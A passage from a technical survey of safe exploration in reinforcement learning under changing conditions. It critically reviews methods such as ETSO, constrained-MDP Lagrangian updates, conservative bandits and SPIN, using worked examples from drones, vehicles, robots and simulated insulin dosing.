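Here $\sigma(\theta)$ is the prediction's uncertainty, $w$ allows for measurement noise, and $a$ sets the sensitivity. After an alarm, ETSO deletes all its data except the latest measurement, flies once with a backup controller and starts a new safe search from there, with a new safety threshold based on the backup's performance. After a fixed number of rounds, it stops exploring and uses the best controller it has found, but the detector keeps running.

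The detector comes from *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022), which used it for searches without safety limits. It doesn't require an estimate of how fast the environment changes, but it can detect a change only at the settings that the agent has just tried. Like a Shewhart chart, it tests each measurement separately, so a single gust of wind could cause a reset. It is also least sensitive when the agent explores, because the agent then favours settings with a large $\sigma(\theta)$.

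ETSO's safety argument depends on three strong assumptions: the backup controller is safe in every possible regime, the detector catches every change that matters, and the controller in use when the change happens does not crash the drone before the alarm. Li and colleagues object that such a trigger may be unreliable during changes.

Holzapfel and colleagues compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that stopped exploring after a fixed number of rounds and one that never stopped. Partway through, they changed the drone's dynamics by reducing its attitude controller's gains to 65% in simulation and 40% on real drones.

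| Method | Crashes in simulation | Crashes on real drones |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, continued exploration | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, limited exploration | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| ETSO | 0 | 0 of 10 |

The simulation clearly shows the danger of exploring with an outdated safe set. The hardware results are consistent with this, but a difference of two crashes in ten runs could easily be due to chance. When the researchers instead made a slight change to the flight path that barely affected performance, ETSO didn't reset.

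### Shrink first, then explore

Bandit algorithms respond to an alarm by exploring more widely. An agent that must certify safety should first shrink its safe set and then explore inside what remains. The order matters because the states most useful for expanding the set often lie near its edge, where the safety margin is smallest.

In the earlier example, a point 0.3 from the measured spot has a guaranteed safety value of 0.4. If a regime change lowers safety everywhere by 0.5, the measured spot is still safe at 0.5, but the value at the other point may be −0.1. If the largest possible drop is known to be 0.5, the agent can reduce the radius from 0.4 to 0.15 as soon as the alarm sounds, then measure the spot again. A reading of 0.9 would extend the radius to 0.35, while a reading of 0.5 would leave it at 0.15.

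After a false alarm, this procedure restores most of the safe set with a few measurements, so even a very sensitive detector can be used to trigger it.

The harder case is when the original safe position has become dangerous. Suppose safety there falls from 1.0 to 0.1 while safety 0.4 away rises to 0.9, which the slope limit of 2 allows. An agent at the second position would be safe if it stayed but would enter danger if it retreated to the original one. When the agent shrinks its safe set, it must therefore keep the region that recent data certify rather than return to its starting point. A new measurement of 0.9 at its current position certifies a radius of 0.35 around it.

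TVSafeOpt can follow a safe region in this way if the region moves slowly enough for the agent to certify new settings before the old ones expire. After an abrupt change, there may be no certified settings left. TVSafeOpt then stops, but the compressors keep running, and someone still has to decide how to operate them. ETSO always has a backup, but it assumes the backup is safe and tests that assumption only by using it. Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion has a similar weakness, because it requires that the agent can return to its home state but does not check whether that state is still safe.

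If neither the agent's current position nor any nearby state has a valid certificate, further exploration cannot be certified. The agent then needs a fallback whose safety does not depend on data from the old regime, such as a tested shutdown procedure or a human operator.

### A test on a real vehicle

Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, tested cautious exploration on a real electric vehicle by tuning the heat pump that cools its cabin. The agent chose the target for subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. The reward combined energy efficiency with how closely the air matched the requested temperature. Refrigerant pressure after the compressor had to stay below a fixed limit.

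The agent started from a subcooling target known to be safe. It first tried targets 0.5 °C above and below this to find out which direction raised the pressure. A Gaussian process then estimated the reward for each target, and the agent tested those with the most uncertain estimates among the targets that might still be the best. When it moved beyond the tested range and closer to the pressure limit, it took smaller steps as the pressure rose. With the paper's settings, the step had shrunk to about 0.18 °C when the pressure was 1 bar below the limit, where exploration ended.

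In simulation, the agent stayed within the pressure limit and settled on 23.7 °C after 18 experiments, or about 1.5 hours. The true optimum was 24 °C. Random exploration took 25 experiments and a method guided only by uncertainty took 22, and both exceeded the limit.

Garg and colleagues then ran two tests on a vehicle in a climate chamber at 35 °C, with pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar. The pressure stayed below the limit in both. The best target was 14.4 °C, and the agent chose 15.3 °C in one test and 14.8 °C in the other. In both cases, the reward was within 2% of the maximum.

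The vehicle tests were less demanding than the simulation, because the pressure would have reached its limit only at targets above 21 °C, far from the optimum. The method relies on pressure rising or falling steadily with the target and, unlike SafeMDP, has no proof of safety.

Conditions stayed constant within each test, so the study does not show how the method would perform after a regime change. On a hotter day, the same target would normally produce a higher pressure, and the agent's earlier readings would make nearby targets look safer than they were. The vehicle's direct pressure measurements would still show how safe the current target was, but the agent would need to take new measurements in small steps before its safety estimates for other targets were reliable.

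## Limits on harm when dynamics change

A safe set excludes particular states or actions, but many real limits are looser. A factory may have a yearly emissions allowance, and a warehouse may tolerate a low rate of minor bumps. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), which cap expected cost, leave every action available and penalize harm instead. After a regime change, the penalty may be too low, and the algorithm takes time to raise it.

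### How the price works, and why it lags

Let $R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ per episode, $C(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the limit. The Lagrangian combines them into one score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest score at the current price. After each episode with cost $C$, the algorithm adjusts the price with step size η:

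$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\bigr).$$

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a fast route with a reward of 60 or a slow one with a reward of 35, and harm is limited to 10 units per episode. At first the fast route causes 8 units of harm, so the penalty per unit of harm (the Lagrange multiplier) stays at zero and the robot always takes that route. Then the floor wears out, and the fast route now causes 30 units of harm and the slow one 5. The robot keeps taking the fast route until the penalty reaches 1, where the two routes have equal scores. With a step size of 0.01 and harm 20 units over the limit, the penalty rises by 0.2 per episode, so it takes five episodes to reach 1, and 100 units of excess harm accrue.

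Exceeding the limit by less in each episode would not reduce the total excess harm, which equals the required rise in the Lagrange multiplier divided by the step size. That total is 100 whether the cost is 20 over the limit for five episodes or 2 over for fifty. Dividing the multiplier by the step size turns its update into Page's CUSUM recursion, with excess cost as the evidence and 100 as the threshold. Like CUSUM, the update cannot distinguish a spill that someone mops up after five episodes from permanent damage.

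A step size of 0.1 would raise the penalty weight by 2 after a single episode, and the robot would switch after 20 units of excess harm. But if the measured harm varied by 20 from one episode to the next, the penalty weight would also jump by 2 at random.

Once the price has reached 1, the robot keeps switching between the slow and fast routes. Each slow trip is 5 under the limit and lowers the price by 0.05, which makes the fast route attractive again. In the long run, the robot takes the fast route about once in five trips. Its average cost is exactly 10, although every fast trip costs 30.

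The robot in this example already knows both routes. An agent with a neural network must first learn the safer behaviour, and the penalty weight keeps rising while it does, often higher than necessary. Some versions adjust the weight with a PID controller, a standard control-engineering method that also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. For instance, a term equal to 0.05 times the current excess would add 1 to the penalty weight after one episode.

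### Restarts on a schedule

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, proved the first bounds on both regret and violation for CMDPs in which rewards, constraints and dynamics all change. They state the constraint as a utility that must be at least $b$, which is the same idea with the sign reversed. In each episode, their algorithm makes actions with a high combined value more likely:

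$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,e^{\alpha\,(Q_r(s,a)+\mu Q_g(s,a))}.$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_g$ are the estimated values of action $a$ for reward and utility, μ is the dual variable and α is a step size. The algorithm then updates μ and re-estimates the values, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

The algorithm has no change detector. Instead, it resets the policy at fixed intervals to choose every action with equal probability, so that the agent explores enough in case the environment has changed. It discards old data on a separate schedule.

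These restarts can be very frequent. Consider a run of one million ten-step episodes with a combined variation budget of 100, about what ten abrupt changes could use up, and suppose some policy always exceeds the required utility by at least 1. For problems with a table of states and actions, the formula gives a restart every 464 episodes. The agent would return to random behaviour more than 2,100 times for ten changes, and each return carries the same risk as DARLING's random probing. The policy also changes slowly between restarts. Even with exact estimates and a constraint penalty of zero, an action worth 1 more than another would be only about twice as likely as the other by the next restart.

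Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, present Non-stationary Triple-Q, which learns without estimating a model of the environment. The algorithm keeps one table of reward values, one table of utility values and a running total of the utility shortfall, $Z$. It divides the run into frames. During a frame, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of reward value and $Z/\eta$ times utility value, so a larger $Z$ gives utility more weight. At the end of the frame, the algorithm clears both tables and adds the frame's average shortfall to $Z$.

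The weight on the constraint therefore stays fixed throughout each frame. For one million episodes and a budget of 100, a frame lasts about 185 episodes, and the agent must accumulate a shortfall of about 13,600 units before the weight rises by 1. This is the same lag as in the warehouse example, on a much larger scale.

Wei and colleagues nevertheless prove zero violation in the long run. The agent aims for slightly more utility than the constraint requires, and the surplus eventually offsets any earlier shortfall. The extra amount must be small enough for some policy to achieve, and making it that small requires a very long run. For ten states, two actions, ten-step episodes and a margin of 1, the theorem's condition requires about $10^{56}$ episodes.

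The table gives growth rates for tabular problems, where $T$ is the number of episodes. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and dependence on problem size.

| Method | What the designer must know | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, with forecasts | Total variation, and variation of the constraint and dynamics between restarts | $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{5/6}$ to $T^{3/4}$ |
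| Ding and Lavaei, with a safety margin | Total variation and size of the margin | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | Total variation | $T^{4/5}$ | Zero if $T$ is large enough |
| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | No variation budget | $T^{8/9}$ | Zero if $T$ is large enough |

In the version with forecasts, the designer can trade the regret rate against the violation rate. Over a million episodes, the setting with the lowest regret rate gives 10,000 for regret and 100,000 for violation, while the balanced setting gives about 32,000 for each. In the last version, a bandit algorithm tries different restart schedules and learns which works best. Using it raises the regret rate for a million episodes from about 63,000 to 215,000.

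The constants matter too. For the small problem above, with every hidden constant set to 1, Ding and Lavaei's violation bound under a safety margin exceeds the largest possible violation until the run passes about 630 million episodes.

The information the designer needs is also hard to obtain for an unexpected fault. Ding and Lavaei suggest the version that uses forecasts for systems such as power grids, where operators can predict demand. The other three versions assume that in every episode some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. This assumption fails if a regime change makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, even briefly.

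### Harm that later caution cannot undo

Both papers measure violation as a running total in which surpluses cancel shortfalls. Ding and Lavaei define it over $M$ episodes as

$$\Bigl[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(b_m-V_m\bigr)\Bigr]_+,$$

where $V_m$ is the expected utility in episode $m$, $b_m$ is the required level, and the plus sign means that a negative total counts as zero. In the warehouse, 100 units of excess harm followed by 20 slow trips would give a total violation of zero. That is reasonable for an energy supplier that has to balance supply and demand over a year, which is one of Ding and Lavaei's examples. It is not reasonable for drug doses, because a low dose next month does not undo an overdose today.

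Positive violation is a stricter measure that adds up shortfalls and ignores surpluses. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes a bandit method whose regret and positive violation both grow no faster than $\sqrt T+C$, where $C$ measures how much the losses and constraints change. Some dependence on the amount of change is unavoidable, because a 2009 proof shows that if constraints can change arbitrarily from round to round, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret and average violation both shrink towards zero. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) also gives bounds for changing constraints, with and without regularity assumptions. Both 2026 papers concern bandits, which have no state transitions. Even a bound on positive violation allows all the harm to occur in the first episodes after a change.

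Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, criticise average guarantees for a similar reason: individual policies can exceed the limit during training while the average looks acceptable. They analyse a method that, with high probability, keeps every policy within the limits as it learns. It maximises

$$V_0+\eta\sum_i\ln V_i,$$

where $V_0$ is the expected reward and $V_i$ is the remaining margin on constraint $i$. The effective price of using up the margin is $\eta/V_i$. With η = 0.1, it is 0.1 when the margin is 1 and 10 when the margin is 0.01, so the price rises before the policy crosses the limit instead of afterwards. The extra safety requires more data. Halving the acceptable error in reward takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 for the best comparable method that only controls the average.

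The proof assumes that the environment never changes. If a regime change puts the current policy outside a limit, $V_i$ becomes negative and its logarithm is undefined. The weight $\eta/V_i$ also changes sign, so an agent that kept applying the update would move further outside the limit. A live system would have to switch to a different rule at that point.

### Robots that lose and regain their legs

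The theory mostly covers small or highly structured problems. For agents with neural networks, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) presents three simulated benchmarks that test whether an agent can adapt to a change, stay within a safety limit and retain the skills it needs when an earlier regime returns. Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

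Two of the benchmarks use the running robots HalfCheetah and Ant. Every million steps, HalfCheetah loses or regains its front or back leg, and Ant loses or regains its two front or two back legs. The robots earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit of 3.21 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.62 for Ant. In the third benchmark, a robotic arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the three tasks, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lies on its side.

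Coursey and colleagues propose two methods based on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. EWC adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_i \frac{w}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight in the network, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of an earlier task, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ measures how strongly $\theta_i$ affected the agent's choices in the earlier task. The penalty discourages changes to important weights but lets unimportant ones change freely.

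Safe EWC also subtracts five times the cost from the reward. This penalty's weight is fixed, so it has no lag after a regime change, but it may be too high or too low. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and divides each sample's contribution to $F_i$ by 1 plus its cost. A step with the mug on its side counts only 1/91 as much as a safe step, so the weights behind that behaviour have less protection. A step over the speed limit still counts half as much as a safe step. The method does not discourage the agent from repeating the unsafe behaviour.

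The HalfCheetah results are averages over five random seeds and all tasks. Forgetting is the share of the reward gained on a task that the agent has lost by the time the task returns. PPO ignores cost, CPO constrains each policy update, and the next two methods use a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
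| PPO with a multiplier | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

For the arm, the next table gives the share of successful attempts instead of reward. Experience replay ran out of memory on both of these benchmarks.

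| Method | Ant: reward | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 | 12% | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
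| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with about a fifth less reward than PPO. Its cost advantage is convincing on Ant, but on HalfCheetah its advantage over CPO is small compared with the variation between seeds. Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as PPO with ordinary EWC on all three benchmarks.

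It isn't clear how much EWC contributes to Safe EWC. On HalfCheetah, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.242, and forgetting fell to 0.180 only when the cost penalty was added too. Coursey and colleagues did not report results for PPO with only the penalty, which might have done equally well.

They also tried adding the penalty to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The result matched ordinary PPO with EWC to the last printed digit. It is more likely that the penalty had no effect than that, as they suggest, it was too weak relative to the other terms. A cost the agent has already incurred is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the direction in which training moves the weights.

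On the arm, no method was both safe and successful. Safe EWC subtracts 450 from the reward at every step while the mug is on its side, which may have taught the arm to stay away from the target. CPO completed most tasks, but its cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed. On HalfCheetah, every method that Coursey and colleagues plotted, including Safe EWC, had more violations at the start of a new task.

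All of these agents received a signal when the task changed. EWC depends on this signal because it must save the weights and measure their importance at the end of each task. If the alarm came late, EWC would save weights that had already begun to adapt to the new regime. Coursey and colleagues left detection out to test the learning methods separately, so their results show how agents perform after a perfect alarm with no delay.

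The limits are also soft, so the agent may exceed them but incurs a penalty. In the running tasks, a robot that stumbles after losing a leg usually stays below the speed limit, so performing badly is safe. A regime change that makes the old behaviour dangerous would be a harder test.

### Tightening limits before a change

A penalty on harm rises only after harm has occurred. In three preprints from 2026, Tomashevskiy instead tightens limits when a model predicts that conditions are about to change. All three use a simulated car merging onto a motorway. Traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise change between regimes, which the preprints call contexts.

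Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compares the predicted change with the agent's ability to adapt. A neural network summarises recent driving as a list of numbers, and a second network predicts that list a short time ahead. If $A_t$ is the distance between the current and predicted lists, and $K$ is the largest distance from which the agent has reliably recovered in the past, their ratio sets the risk threshold:

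$$\rho_t=\frac{A_t}{K},\qquad \tau_t=\tau_0-k\max(0,\ \rho_t-1).$$

A filter rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds $\tau_t$. For example, suppose the agent usually recovers from shifts of up to 2, the normal threshold $\tau_0$ is 0.3, and $k$ is 0.2. A predicted shift of 3 makes the ratio 1.5 and lowers the threshold to 0.2. While the ratio is above 1, the method can also subtract a penalty from the reward for risky actions.

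This rule responds only to changes that the model predicts. Before an unexpected jump, the predicted list stays close to the current one, so the ratio is low. After the jump, the current list has changed, but the prediction has probably changed with it. The threshold could therefore stay at its normal level throughout an abrupt regime change, when the agent most needs protection.

The experiment used a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates action values with a neural network, over 20,000 steps and ten seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation.

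| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Action filter only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The filter appears to help, but we can learn little from these numbers about recovery from a change. The regime switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so the 1,000 steps after any switch contained about 500 more switches, leaving no time to adapt to one regime before the next began.

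The rows for the penalty alone and the filter alone also contradict the definitions. In both, the violation rate is lower for the worst 1,000-step stretch than for the average of the 1,000-step stretches after switches, which is impossible. Either some of these figures are wrong or the experiment measured them differently.

### A budget for each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, combines the adjustment-speed rule with two other limits. One increases the required following distance and other margins when the model predicts heavier or more aggressive traffic. The other divides the remaining safety budget among the steps still to come:

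$$\tau_t=\frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho_t-1)}.$$

$B_t$ is the unspent budget, $N_t$ is the number of steps left and $R_t$ is the predicted risk, while α and β set how strongly the limit responds. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, each step may normally use 0.1. If $\alpha R_t$ is 0.5, β is 1 and the adaptation ratio is 1.5, the allowance falls to 0.05. Unlike the long-run totals in CMDP theory, this budget only goes down, so the agent cannot cause serious harm now and make up for it later, provided the filter's cost estimates are right.

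Under strong changes, the unconstrained agent averaged 165.10 violations, compared with 4.76 for an agent with fixed limits and 1.55 for the adaptive method. Average reward fell from 177.56 to 119.48 with fixed limits and to 109.70 with adaptive ones. Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adaptive limits removed two-thirds of the rest but lowered average reward by another 8%.

The method read the current regime directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do. Tomashevskiy also reports a standard deviation of 0.01 across 30 runs, which is puzzling because whole-number counts that average 1.55 must have a standard deviation of about 0.5 or more. The figures may be averages over many episodes per run.

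### Collisions in merging traffic

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports the largest reductions in collisions. The regime may change between episodes but not within one. The method, FC-Goal, identifies the regime from the first moments of driving, then cautiously estimates the car's future clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed.

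Because the predicted regime may be wrong, the method also considers a range of plausible alternatives around it. It makes the range wide enough to have covered a chosen share of past prediction errors, such as 90%. The filter simulates several action sequences and accepts only those that keep a positive clearance across the whole range.

The table gives collision rates for a DQN and a PPO agent, averaged over three seeds.

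| Chance that the regime changes between episodes | DQN, no limits | DQN, with limits | PPO, no limits | PPO, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.55% | 0.21% | 5.44% | 0.21% |
| 5% | 9.34% | 0.12% | 5.72% | 0.28% |
| 15% | 9.90% | 0.74% | 10.95% | 0.31% |
| 30% | 18.83% | 0.20% | 16.21% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 19.12% | 0.95% | 16.56% | 0.20% |

As changes became more frequent, the unconstrained DQN's collision rate rose from 0.0555 to 0.1912. With the limits on, the rate never exceeded 0.0095. Reward was also higher with the limits in eight of the ten comparisons.

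A test of the separate parts, with a 30% chance of change, raises doubts about the role of forecasting, because allowing for forecast errors helped much more than the forecasts themselves. The collision rate, averaged over both agents, was 17.52% with no limits and 6.72% with a fixed limit. Adapting the limit to the current regime reduced it to 2.74%, and adding forecasts reduced it to 2.03%. Calibrating the range of alternatives to allow for forecast errors then reduced it to 0.21%.

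The filter, as printed, also checks the next few steps of the current episode against regimes predicted for later episodes, although the paper assumes that the regime cannot change during an episode. Some of the benefit may come from testing each action against a wider range of traffic conditions rather than from anticipating regime changes.

Tomashevskiy also tested the method on highway, intersection and racetrack layouts. The reported reductions in collisions range from 92% to 97%. However, the labels for the highway and merging results appear to be swapped, because the averages listed for the highway exactly match those for merging. If so, the collision rate on the highway fell from 14.76% to 1.88%, a reduction of only 87%.

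Together, the three preprints provide reasonable evidence that an action filter prevents most collisions in this simulator. They provide weaker evidence that forecasts or adjustment speed add much to a well-chosen fixed filter. One researcher wrote all three, no independent group has replicated them, and none of the experiments uses a Lagrangian method or another published safe-learning algorithm as a baseline.

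All three methods also need a fallback for when no action passes the filter. In FC-Goal, the car brakes and stays in its lane. The filter is most likely to reject every option in dense, fast traffic, where sudden braking can cause a collision.

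## Deferring to a trusted policy or a mentor

An agent that cannot find an acceptable action of its own needs something to fall back on. Many systems already have a baseline policy, such as a company's current website or a doctor's initial prescription. Others have a mentor, a person or trusted program that the agent can ask for an action.

### A budget for experiments

Conservative exploration keeps the agent's total reward above $1-\alpha$ times what the baseline would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a company that wants to test new content on its website but can never afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue. The current website is the default arm of a bandit, with average reward $\mu_0$. If the agent plays arm $a_s$ in round $s$, its budget after $t$ rounds is

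$$B_t=\bigl(\mu_{a_1}+\mu_{a_2}+\dots+\mu_{a_t}\bigr)-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0.$$

The budget must never become negative. With α = 0.1 and $\mu_0=1$, each default round adds 0.1 to the budget and each round with no reward subtracts 0.9. A thousand default rounds therefore add 100, enough for 111 rounds at a reward of 0 or 250 rounds at a reward of 0.5. Trying an arm with a reward of 0.9 or more doesn't reduce the budget.

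The agent doesn't know the other arms' averages, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, assumes the worst plausible case. The upper-confidence-bound rule proposes an arm, and the algorithm checks whether the budget would stay positive if every arm earned only the lower limit of its confidence range. If not, the agent plays the default arm. An untested arm counts as earning nothing, so the agent can't try one until round ten. When later evidence raises an arm's lower limit, its earlier plays count as using less of the budget. A hundred plays use 90 units when the limit is 0, but only 10 when it is 0.8.

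A simpler method, which saves a large budget before running an ordinary bandit algorithm, has about ten times that algorithm's worst-case regret in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds an amount of regret that grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid additional regret of about this size.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to problems with many states, where going back to the baseline may not rebuild the budget. An experiment might leave a delivery robot at the far end of a building, where even the baseline policy earns no reward for a long time. The paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates a range of plausible models from its data. It plans a policy in the most favourable model, then predicts that policy's reward in the least favourable one.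 If the policy fails the budget test, the agent runs the baseline instead.

In a simulated stock-control task, the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any α that Garcelon and colleagues tried, while the same algorithm without the budget test often did. The theory assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, so it does not cover environments with traps.

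The budget, like the running totals in constrained decision problems, lets an earlier surplus offset later harm. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode.

### When the baseline gets worse

These methods rely on a stable baseline. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), that reward may vary from round to round, but the basic version assumes that the agent knows it in every round. Wu and colleagues also study a setting in which the other arms' rewards can change in any way, but the baseline's reward stays fixed.

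The proofs therefore do not cover a regime change that lowers the baseline's reward, but we can infer the consequences from the budget formula. Suppose the baseline's reward falls from 1 to 0.4 after the agent has saved 100 units.

| Standard the agent must meet | Effect of a baseline round | Effect of a zero-reward round | Zero-reward rounds that 100 units buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the baseline, before the change | +0.1 | −0.9 | 111 |
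| 90% of the baseline, after the change | +0.04 | −0.36 | 277 |
| 90% of the baseline's old reward | −0.5 | −0.9 | 111 |

If the standard falls with the baseline, the agent may run more than twice as many worthless experiments while the company is already losing money. If the standard stays at its old level, playing the baseline uses up the 100-unit budget in 200 rounds. An agent that tracked the budget correctly would then stop experimenting and play the baseline permanently, falling further behind the standard each round, even if another arm now gave a reward of 1.

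When $\mu_0$ is given as a known number, Conservative UCB never updates it and so would not detect the loss. The version that estimates $\mu_0$ would react slowly. After 1,000 rounds at 1 and another 1,000 at 0.4, its estimate would still be 0.7.

A change detector on the baseline's rewards could help if the agent runs the baseline often enough to supply data. After an alarm, the agent should reset its accumulated surplus over the baseline to zero and measure the baseline again. A company that needs a minimum income also has to state it as an absolute limit, because a percentage of a failing baseline's reward can't guarantee it.

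### Forecasting a candidate's performance

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, allow the baseline's performance to change over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, starts with a safe policy and deploys a candidate only if it is likely to do better in the coming episodes:

1. SPIN estimates what the candidate would have earned in each past episode. If the candidate was twice as likely as the policy in use to take the recorded actions, the rewards that followed count double.
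2. It fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends the curve into the future. It does the same for the baseline.
3. To measure the uncertainty of each forecast, it flips the signs of the curve's errors at random, fits the curve again and repeats this 500 times. Statisticians call this method the wild bootstrap.
4. It deploys the candidate only if the lower limit of the candidate's forecast is above the upper limit of the baseline's.

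SPIN uses one part of the data to search for candidates and another to test them, because the candidate that looks best among many may do so only by chance.

Suppose a candidate policy would have earned 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the last four episodes, and the baseline 4, 5, 6 and 7. A test based on past averages would favour the candidate, which averages 8.5 compared with the baseline's 5.5. But if both trends continue, the candidate will earn 6 in the next episode and the baseline 8.

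Chandak and colleagues first tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system where a user's interest in each product rose and fell with the seasons. They compared it with a similar test based on past averages and with a version that made forecasts but deployed candidates without testing them. The gain is the improvement over the baseline on a normalised scale. The unsafe rate is how often the policy in use was worse than the baseline, and the target was at most 5%.

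| Speed of change | SPIN: gain | SPIN: unsafe | Past averages: gain | Past averages: unsafe | No test: gain | No test: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.73 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 4.7% | 0.12 | 19.8% | 0.22 | 37.6% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 6.4% | 0.07 | 15.3% | 0.16 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 6.6% | 0.07 | 11.9% | 0.19 | 38.6% |

SPIN slightly missed the target at the two highest speeds. Its forecast ranges are only approximate when data is limited, and it reuses old test data to narrow them, so successive tests are not fully independent. The test on past averages was least safe when change was slowest. Faster change made its estimates noisier, so fewer candidates passed and the system kept the baseline more often.

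The second simulation concerned insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, with each episode covering one day. The policy calculated doses from a standard formula,

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{meal size}}{CR},$$

and the baseline was a doctor's initial choice of $CF$ and $CR$. The simulated patient's response to insulin drifted back and forth, so the best values changed. Chandak and colleagues ran 1,000 combinations of algorithm settings at each of four speeds. SPIN and the test on past averages improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept the unsafe rate near 5%. It did so even though the patient's response did not exactly follow the kind of curve that SPIN assumes.

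SPIN is not designed for abrupt regime changes. Chandak and colleagues exclude sudden jumps in performance, such as those that follow damage to a robot. A smooth curve fitted to data from both sides of a jump could give badly wrong forecasts for both the candidate and the baseline. Using only data from after an alarm would avoid this, but SPIN would then have to keep the baseline until it had enough new episodes, even if the baseline had become dangerous.

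SPIN also requires the policy in use to take every action in every state with at least a small probability. Otherwise the data could not show how a candidate that prefers a different action would perform. This random variation may be harmless in a recommender system, but it is a serious problem if one action is a dangerous dose.

### Handing over control when uncertain

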